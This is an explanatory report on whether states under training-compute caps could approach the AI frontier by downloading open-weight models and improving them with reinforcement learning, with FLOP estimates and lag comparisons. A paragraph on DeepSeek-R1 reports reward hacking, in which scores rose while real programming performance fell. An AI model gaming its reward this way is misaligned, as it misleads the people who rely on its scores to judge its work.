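# Reinforcement learning and scaffolding on open-weight models as a way around caps on training runs

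## Training-run caps and the stages at which a model gains ability

A training-run cap is a legal or treaty limit on the amount of computation used to train one AI model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An AI chip performs hundreds of trillions of them a second. In an early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) would have states prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations), regulate those above 10^21, and meet at least once a year to review the limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keep the ban at 10^24, require inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22, and add a lower cap on further training of existing models. They work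 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until someone can build it safely.

Both texts are proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Existing law is milder. The EU AI Act, for instance, imposes duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but companies may still train them.

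A training run at the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap as of mid-2025, many with parameters that anyone can download. A state could download one of these models and keep improving it while complying with the cap. How close that would bring the state to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, depends on how models gain ability and on which of those gains would count toward the cap.

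### Why the limits fall on compute

MIRI would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until training has finished, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. Compute can be estimated in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that developers already make this estimate, because a state-of-the-art run often uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars.

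Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run uses, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues build their verification scheme on this fact. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow no cluster larger than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips, about $500,000 for sixteen in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it could hardly break the cap. But a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days at the same rate, and at roughly that size Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone would find the site.

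Compute also tracks ability, though only roughly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text. With model size and data well matched to the budget, loss followed a power law in compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Heim and Koessler regard compute as hard to game because of this regularity. With a given set of algorithms, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model.

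Training compute predicts a model's loss more reliably than its ability or risk. Lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but neither relation is smooth, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer tests. A cap relies much more heavily on the same measure, since it forbids the run outright. MIRI argues that because no one knows how much compute a catastrophic system would take, the limit should sit well below today's frontier. That is a fair argument for a low limit, but it doesn't make FLOP a less crude measure of risk.

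The power law also assumes fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Under Miotti's draft, states are expected to lower the threshold for this reason, while Scher and colleagues pair the cap with restrictions on research.

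### From pretraining to scaffold

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a typical large example, a Chinese model pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

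Post-training covers all training after that, and it changes the parameters again. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. Kimi K2's developers generated many demonstrations in which the model used simulated and real software tools, then trained the model further with RL.

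Inference is the running of the finished model after training, when its weights stay fixed. A user can still get better answers by using more computation, for example by letting the model reason at greater length or by taking the best of many attempts. A scaffold, or harness, is ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts and a loop in which to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a scaffold that gives the Claude models access to files and external tools, which makes them far more useful for programming without changing their weights.

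Caps follow the division between training and inference. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Existing law makes a similar distinction. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold regimes, finds none that attaches an obligation to inference. It is less certain that inspectors could enforce the distinction. Monitoring can currently tell training from inference by their computational signatures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures may converge. RL already mixes the two, because the model has to generate rollouts before it can learn from them.

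An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further, so an outsider can enter this sequence partway through. Kimi offers two versions of K2, one straight from pretraining and one after post-training. Either can serve as a base model, which here means any existing model from which further training starts, whoever trained it. An outsider who starts from either version pays only for the training they add.

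### Counting the FLOP

Two rules of thumb give the size of each bill:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

running FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight coding model, explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the computer must find gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4 operations, for a total of about 6. RL uses 2 operations per parameter for each token the model generates and 6 for each token it then trains on.

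The word "active" matters for most large models of the current kind. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters in all, but a token passes through 8 of its 384 experts, so only about 32 billion parameters do any work on it. The standard practice, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is to count only the experts in use. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) For a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

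6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed cap. Using the full trillion parameters by mistake would give a figure about thirty times too high. To stay within 10^24 FLOP, the developers would have had to stop training after about 5 trillion tokens.

Running the same model takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token answer takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which is negligible compared with training. The model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as pretraining. A single user will never process that many tokens, though a whole country might.

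Both rules leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models read only about a thousand tokens at a time, but with long inputs it can make up most of the total. Kimi K2's developers calculated that doubling the number of attention heads would raise inference compute by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens, which implies that attention already accounted for most of the compute at that length. The factor of 2 is therefore a minimum for an agent working through a long task.

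An inspector without access to the training code would instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Epoch AI puts the last factor at 30 to 50% for large runs. A thousand H100s would finish the example above in about five weeks using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, but in about twelve weeks using 16-bit numbers at 40%. Chip-time alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of compute. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by up to a factor of three either way, so an estimate near a cap may not show whether the run was legal.

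### Why post-training became a problem for caps

When officials wrote the first thresholds, they could mostly ignore everything after pretraining. In a joint 2025 newsletter post, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI put pretraining at 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU AI Act was being drafted. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pretraining. The rest added little to the total, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version of every model would have burdened many small developers for little benefit.

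Given those numbers, the advice was sensible. But the same paper cites estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. A small amount of additional compute could already produce large improvements, most of which a FLOP count did not reflect.

Reasoning models then made the gap hard to overlook. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL on an existing base model, using about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain that base, according to the joint post. That puts pretraining at roughly 83% of the total. Over the RL run, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The DeepMind and Epoch AI writers make a similar comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, and judge that using the same extra compute for more pretraining would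 have made almost no difference. The o1 case is weaker evidence because the writers had to guess at its base model and training compute, and because o1 also used more computation on each answer. RL compute was by then growing much faster than pretraining compute, and the writers expected that it could soon make up the majority of training compute at the frontier.

They add that reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained base. This matters a great deal for a state under a cap, because building such a base is the expensive step and the one a cap would forbid, yet open-weight developers release theirs for free.

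### Two meanings of "approaching the frontier"

Suppose first that every major state accepts the cap. No one may pretrain a stronger base model, and the frontier freezes at the date of the agreement until the parties relax the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the conditions under which they should do so. Under MIRI's proposal, people could keep using the models they already had. A state whose own companies held the best closed models would then have nothing to catch up with. Everyone else would have a fixed gap to close between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on that date. A May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put this lag at four months. Because the gap would not grow, slow methods would be good enough, and any gain would be permanent.

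Even if a cap on training runs freezes the frontier, post-training might carry a model past it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. MIRI distinguishes caps meant to hold AI at its present level from caps meant only to prevent superintelligence. MIRI aims only to prevent superintelligence, but because no one knows how far present AI is from that point, it recommends staying below the current frontier as a precaution.

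In the other case, some states accept a cap and others do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, the next closest actor might catch up in a couple of years. After that, the frontier would keep advancing outside the capped states, and for them "approaching the frontier" would mean keeping their lag short year after year.

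The same improvement is worth much less to a capped state with uncapped rivals. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute offsets one to two years of growth, or less if algorithms also improve. Even this overstates the benefit to the capped state, because its rivals can apply the same post-training to their newer base models. To keep up, it would need new base models from abroad, so it would depend on developers in uncapped countries continuing to publish their weights.

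## What a capped state can already download

For most of 2026 the strongest open-weight models have come from a few Chinese companies, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* noted in October. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek makes the DeepSeek models. American companies have also released open weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Nvidia and Reflection with new models in October 2026.

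Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many of these models. It also scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard test sets) into one number.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Epoch AI's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | confident | 142.2 |
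| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | confident | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | confident | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | likely | none given |

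All seven exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap that Miotti and MIRI propose. If the estimates were three times too high, Kimi K2 would be at about the cap, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would still be above it.

The Kimi K2 figure follows from the rule of 6 operations per active parameter for each training token. Kimi K2.5 is the same size, about a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, so its higher total implies about 15 trillion more tokens. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and its estimate implies about 36 trillion tokens. These two token counts are calculated from the compute estimates rather than taken from the developers.

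Developers now train models on far more text than they would if they only wanted to minimize training costs. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open models used about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 scaling law recommends. The extra training improves small models, which are cheap to run. The developer pays for that training, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from the lower running costs.

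MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using models made before the agreement, so a state could keep DeepSeek V4 Pro while being forbidden to train anything with more than about a tenth of its compute. The draft also allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an older model, which for V4 Pro would add about 1% to the compute DeepSeek has already used. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, V4 Pro's compute would cost around ten million dollars, excluding salaries and failed experiments. That is a small saving for a government, so the download is valuable mainly because the treaty would prohibit the state from doing the same pretraining itself.

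More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, a closed model from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and an ECI of 126. Kimi K2.5 used less than a third as much compute and scores 22 points higher. It scores about the same as xAI's closed model Grok 4, which may have used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi, though Epoch AI calls its Grok estimate speculative. A capped state that downloaded an open-weight model would benefit from better algorithms and data as well as the compute used to train it.

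The newest models are missing from the table because Epoch AI's dataset has no compute estimate for them. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, higher than any model listed above. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and, as TechInformed reports, later released its weights under a custom licence. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 had sixteen months earlier, so these later models are unlikely to be much smaller.

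### How far the downloads trail the frontier

Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest ECI and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

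Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.6, which beats OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in mid-November 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind the leading closed models when it came out, and it fell further behind each day until a better open model replaced it.

Epoch AI also reports the gap in ability, which averaged 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This number would be more useful than the lag in months if every state accepted a cap and the frontier stopped advancing, because a state can use the lag to estimate its wait only while open developers keep improving their models.

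The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyberattack skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and warns that its findings don't measure abilities outside cyber.

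The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found a longer lag on a broader set of tests. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's ability with a method from school testing:

probability of solving a task = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

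Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method fits abilities and difficulties together, which puts models on one scale even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. On this scale, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

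CAISI's later results were closer to the British ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But it did not run code of its own choosing on a target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

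### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro only about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI found V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on public mathematics and science questions, but behind it on tests that developers could not have trained on: 46% against 63% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages. Similarly, GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 on public graduate-level science questions but 42% against 61% on PortBench.

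This could be due to test contamination, where benchmark questions or close copies of them enter the training data. Developers may also have tuned their models towards well-known tests without seeing the answers. Epoch AI suspects that open developers do more of this tuning, and accepts that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. PortBench alone can't settle the matter, because Chinese models may happen to be weak at a skill it measures. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad.

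Changes in the test set also make trends hard to read, and the different lag estimates can't be combined into a single trend. CAISI counted abstract reasoning as a fifth of V4 Pro's overall result but left it out of the GLM-5.2 assessment, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect an easier set of tests. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, using its own cyber index and GLM-5.3.

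Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A capped state would have good reason to make that effort, so these figures describe the models before the state has done any work on them. However, the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the public frontier is an underestimate of the real one.

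Some estimates of the lag are shorter but narrower in scope. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier on another composite index. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. An open model can therefore match a recent closed model and still be far behind the best one. For work that doesn't resemble public benchmarks, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months seems safer to use.

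### What the files leave out

A government can run a downloaded model without help from its developer. CAISI took GLM-5.2's weights from the public site Hugging Face, put them on its own cloud servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Improving the model is harder, because the developer withholds much of what it used to build it.

Training data is the largest omission from open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An outsider who wants to continue pretraining must assemble a new body of text. If that text is too narrow, the model can lose some older skills as it gains new ones, and the outsider can't mix in the original data to prevent this.

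Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which consist of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and a way to score each attempt. For programming, an environment might be a copy of a real project with a fault and tests that pass once the model fixes it. Developers may build thousands of these environments, which aren't part of the published weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company Cursor trained its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5 and had to supply the data, environments and training system itself.

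Releases usually lack the optimiser state too. During training, a common optimiser called Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to decide how far to move it. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, that is about two trillion numbers. Their absence is inconvenient but doesn't prevent further training, since a new run can start the averages at zero and build them up again.

The lack of a raw checkpoint, meaning the model at the end of pretraining, can matter more. Many developers have published one for at least some of their models, as DeepSeek did for V3, but other releases contain only the finished model. A finished model has habits from its developer's post-training, such as a style of reasoning or a tendency to refuse certain requests, and a state that wants different habits has to train against the old ones.

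The developer's staff also know which experiments failed and how to keep a large run stable, and little of this appears in technical reports. A state with experienced engineers could work out much of this knowledge on its own. A state without them could still use the downloaded model but would find it hard to train further.

### How the stock ages

AISI points out that once a developer has published a model, people can copy it, share it and run it on private systems beyond any monitoring. An agreement could stop new releases but could not recall published weights, which don't wear out.

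A fixed stock of downloaded models still loses value in two ways. The models' knowledge ends where their training data ended, although search tools can supply newer facts. More importantly, the stock falls behind if developers elsewhere keep advancing. If a state had downloaded Qwen3-235B in July 2025 and nothing afterwards, it would have started less than 2 ECI points behind Grok 4, then one of the best closed models. By late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, it would have been more than 13 points behind. A state that had kept downloading could have switched to Kimi K2.6 and been about 8 points behind. These gaps are calculated from Epoch AI's scores, each of which is uncertain by several points, but downloading newer models clearly made a large difference within nine months.

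Open developers have so far released better models in quick succession. Kimi's score on the index rose from 140.6 to 151.6 over four releases between July 2025 and April 2026. The gain from a single release can be small, however. CAISI judged one of the four, Kimi K2 Thinking, only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

Companies can also stop publishing their best models without a treaty requiring it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released within ten days that month, and none has downloadable weights. Alibaba is the most important example because it has published many open models but kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

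The supply of new base models therefore depends heavily on whether China joins the cap. If it stays outside, its companies can keep publishing stronger models, and capped states elsewhere can download them. If China joins, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid its developers from pretraining a successor to any model in the table at the same scale. New base models would then have to come from the United States or another country outside the agreement. If none came, every capped state would be left with the same ageing models.

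## How reinforcement learning improves an existing model, and what it costs

A state that wants a downloaded model to do more than its developer trained it to do has to train it further, and reinforcement learning (RL) has the best public record of doing that cheaply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the fullest account of a large RL run, describes how DeepSeek turned the base version of its V3 model into one that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, then built the more polished R1 by alternating RL with supervised fine-tuning. It published the training method and the weights, and open projects were still using the same RL algorithm in 2026.

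### One training step

At each step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A program then scored every attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, and the training software used the scores to adjust the model's parameters.

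The adjustment follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the usual RL word for the model in training.) GRPO measures each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If a group of attempts earns the scores r_1 to r_G, attempt i has the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

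Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If the model had got seven right, each right attempt would have an advantage of only +0.38, and the single wrong one would have −2.65. The rarer result in a group always gets more weight per attempt.

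GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score, and compares the real score with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model itself. The prediction is also difficult, because a reasoning model often retracts what it wrote earlier, so a partial attempt is a poor guide to the result. GRPO compares the score with the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would use.

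The training software then changes the parameters to increase this quantity:

J = (1/G) × Σ min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

Here π(o_i | q) is the probability that a model writes attempt o_i when given question q. The ratio ρ_i compares the model as it now stands, with parameters θ, to the version that wrote the attempts, so it equals 1 before the first change. At that point the advantages cancel out and the sum is zero, but its slope is not. For the group of eight, leaving out the last term:

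slope of J = (1/8) × Σ A_i × slope of log π_θ(o_i | q)

Each right attempt has a weight of 1.73 / 8 ≈ 0.22, and each wrong one has a weight of about −0.07. A small step along this slope makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so any useless steps in a right attempt are reinforced too. This should largely average out over many groups, because the same useless steps also appear in failed attempts.

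The rest of the formula limits how far the model moves. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a right attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't increase J any further. DeepSeek set a far looser ε of 10 for R1 because it found that a low limit stopped the model from learning from many of its tokens. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from V3 over the run.

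### Why the base must sometimes succeed

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the question, even though it has used as much compute as on any other. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer.

If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one success is:

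1 − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57% for a task the model solves one time in ten, 8% for one in a hundred, and under 1% for one in a thousand. Raising the number of attempts to 64 takes eight times as much compute and still gives less than an even chance on the one-in-a-hundred task. RL of this kind makes a model reliable at tasks it can already do occasionally, but it has no successes to reinforce on tasks the model never solves.

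This is the main reason a strong base matters so much. DeepSeek believes that V3 could produce plausible solutions from the start because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. Part of the ability that appears during RL therefore comes from pretraining.

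Developers can also adjust the tasks to suit the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips, using easy, medium and hard tasks in the ratio 4:3:3. Before RL, it fine-tunes them on about 1,200 successful transcripts from a much larger DeepSeek model, so that they can already produce roughly the right kind of attempt when RL begins.

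### Tasks, checkers and environments

DeepSeek collected about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 software bugs to fix for RL. A program can check the model's answers to all of these, either by matching them to a known answer or by running the model's code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

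Writing and general helpfulness have no such checker, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, a second language model that scores answers by how much people would probably prefer them. But RL trains the model to exploit any mistake in the scoring. In one test, the reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. To limit it, DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. A state using this method should expect larger gains in mathematics and code than in work that only people can judge.

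Slow checking also limits RL. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1-Zero fixed 43% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the ordinary post-trained V3 fixed 42%. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 78% and V3 scored 39%. Both models came from the same base, so R1-Zero's larger lead in mathematics probably reflects what DeepSeek trained it to do.

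A shortage of training tasks can limit RL before a shortage of chips does. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to research a question and write a report, RL on 9,000 tasks stopped helping after about one pass and sometimes made the model worse. With 18,000 tasks, a longer run raised the average score from 68.3 to 69.4. A gain that small is weak evidence, but it suggests that a state would need a steady supply of new tasks as well as computing power.

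### Counting the operations

At 2 operations per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, an attempt of 10,000 tokens by a model of V3's size, with 37 billion active parameters, costs:

(2 + 6) × (37 × 10^9) × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10^15 FLOP

DeepSeek's method also passes each attempt through the frozen reference copy, which adds 2 operations per parameter and brings the total to 10. A reward model of the same size would add 2 more. Checkers that match answers or run tests need almost no AI computation, though they need ordinary processors and time.

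Scoring can take more compute when the judge is larger than the model in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* used a full-size DeepSeek model to convert its trip-planning models' plans into a checkable format. A judge with 37 billion active parameters uses 74 billion operations on each token it reads, while generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model and then training on it takes 56 billion. The judge reads only the finished plan, not the whole transcript, so its total may still be modest, but a FLOP count that covered only the model in training would leave it out.

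People in the industry often describe RL as mostly inference, as the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis does. This is usually true of chip-time, even though generation accounts for only 2 of the 8 operations counted above. The model generates tokens one after another, and for each new token the chips must read the model's weights from memory again while doing relatively little arithmetic. The update uses the chips far better because it processes all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. Some chips also sit idle while the longest attempts finish. And if the developer discards groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, it has generated those tokens without training on them.

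The balance between generation and the update depends on the task. *KPHarness* (2026), which applies GRPO to a game-playing model, used 8 chips for generation and 24 for the update.

Training agents that use tools takes even more chip-time. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web, using 100 steps with 16 questions per step and 8 attempts per question. This took about 1,536 GPU-hours, or about 7 chip-minutes per attempt. R1-Zero used a little over a minute per attempt, although it has four times as many active parameters. Long transcripts and waiting for search results probably account for most of the difference, though the chips may also differ.

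### What R1-Zero gained, and three estimates of its cost

R1-Zero's rise from 10% to 71% on AIME, reported in the joint post by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers, took 8,000 training steps. DeepSeek's revised paper reports a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% over a longer run of 10,400 steps. Part of that gain came in a jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the rise, because DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023 and filtered out text that overlapped with the test.

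The joint post's estimate that the RL took a fifth of V3's pretraining compute goes back to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written before DeepSeek had disclosed how many attempts it used per step. Epoch AI borrowed the numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, and assumed an average length of 4,000 tokens:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

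V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 attempts per step and warned that this number was the weakest part of its estimate, and DeepSeek had in fact used 512.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work published in Nature, gives more details. R1-Zero's training ran on 512 H800s, chips similar to the H100, for about 198 hours. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or 4% of the 2.66 million that V3's pretraining took. If the chips had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, the RL would have used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

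They almost certainly didn't. At 512 attempts per step, 10,400 steps make 5.3 million attempts. If the attempts averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the rule of 10 operations per parameter per token gives 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Attention would raise the total to perhaps 3 × 10^22.

| Basis of the estimate | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining compute | Compared with a 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
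| Epoch AI's assumed number of attempts | 6 × 10^23 | 20% | 6 times over |
| Reported GPU-hours, at pretraining efficiency | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4% | slightly over |
| Reported steps and attempts, with assumed lengths | 1 to 3 × 10^22 | up to 1% | 10 to 30% of it |

The first estimate is now obsolete. The other two can both be right, because one is the amount of arithmetic the chips could have done at pretraining efficiency and the other is the amount they probably did. Together they imply that the chips ran at roughly 2 to 5% of their peak speed during RL, compared with 23% during pretraining. Epoch AI had thought a rate of about 5% was unrealistically low.

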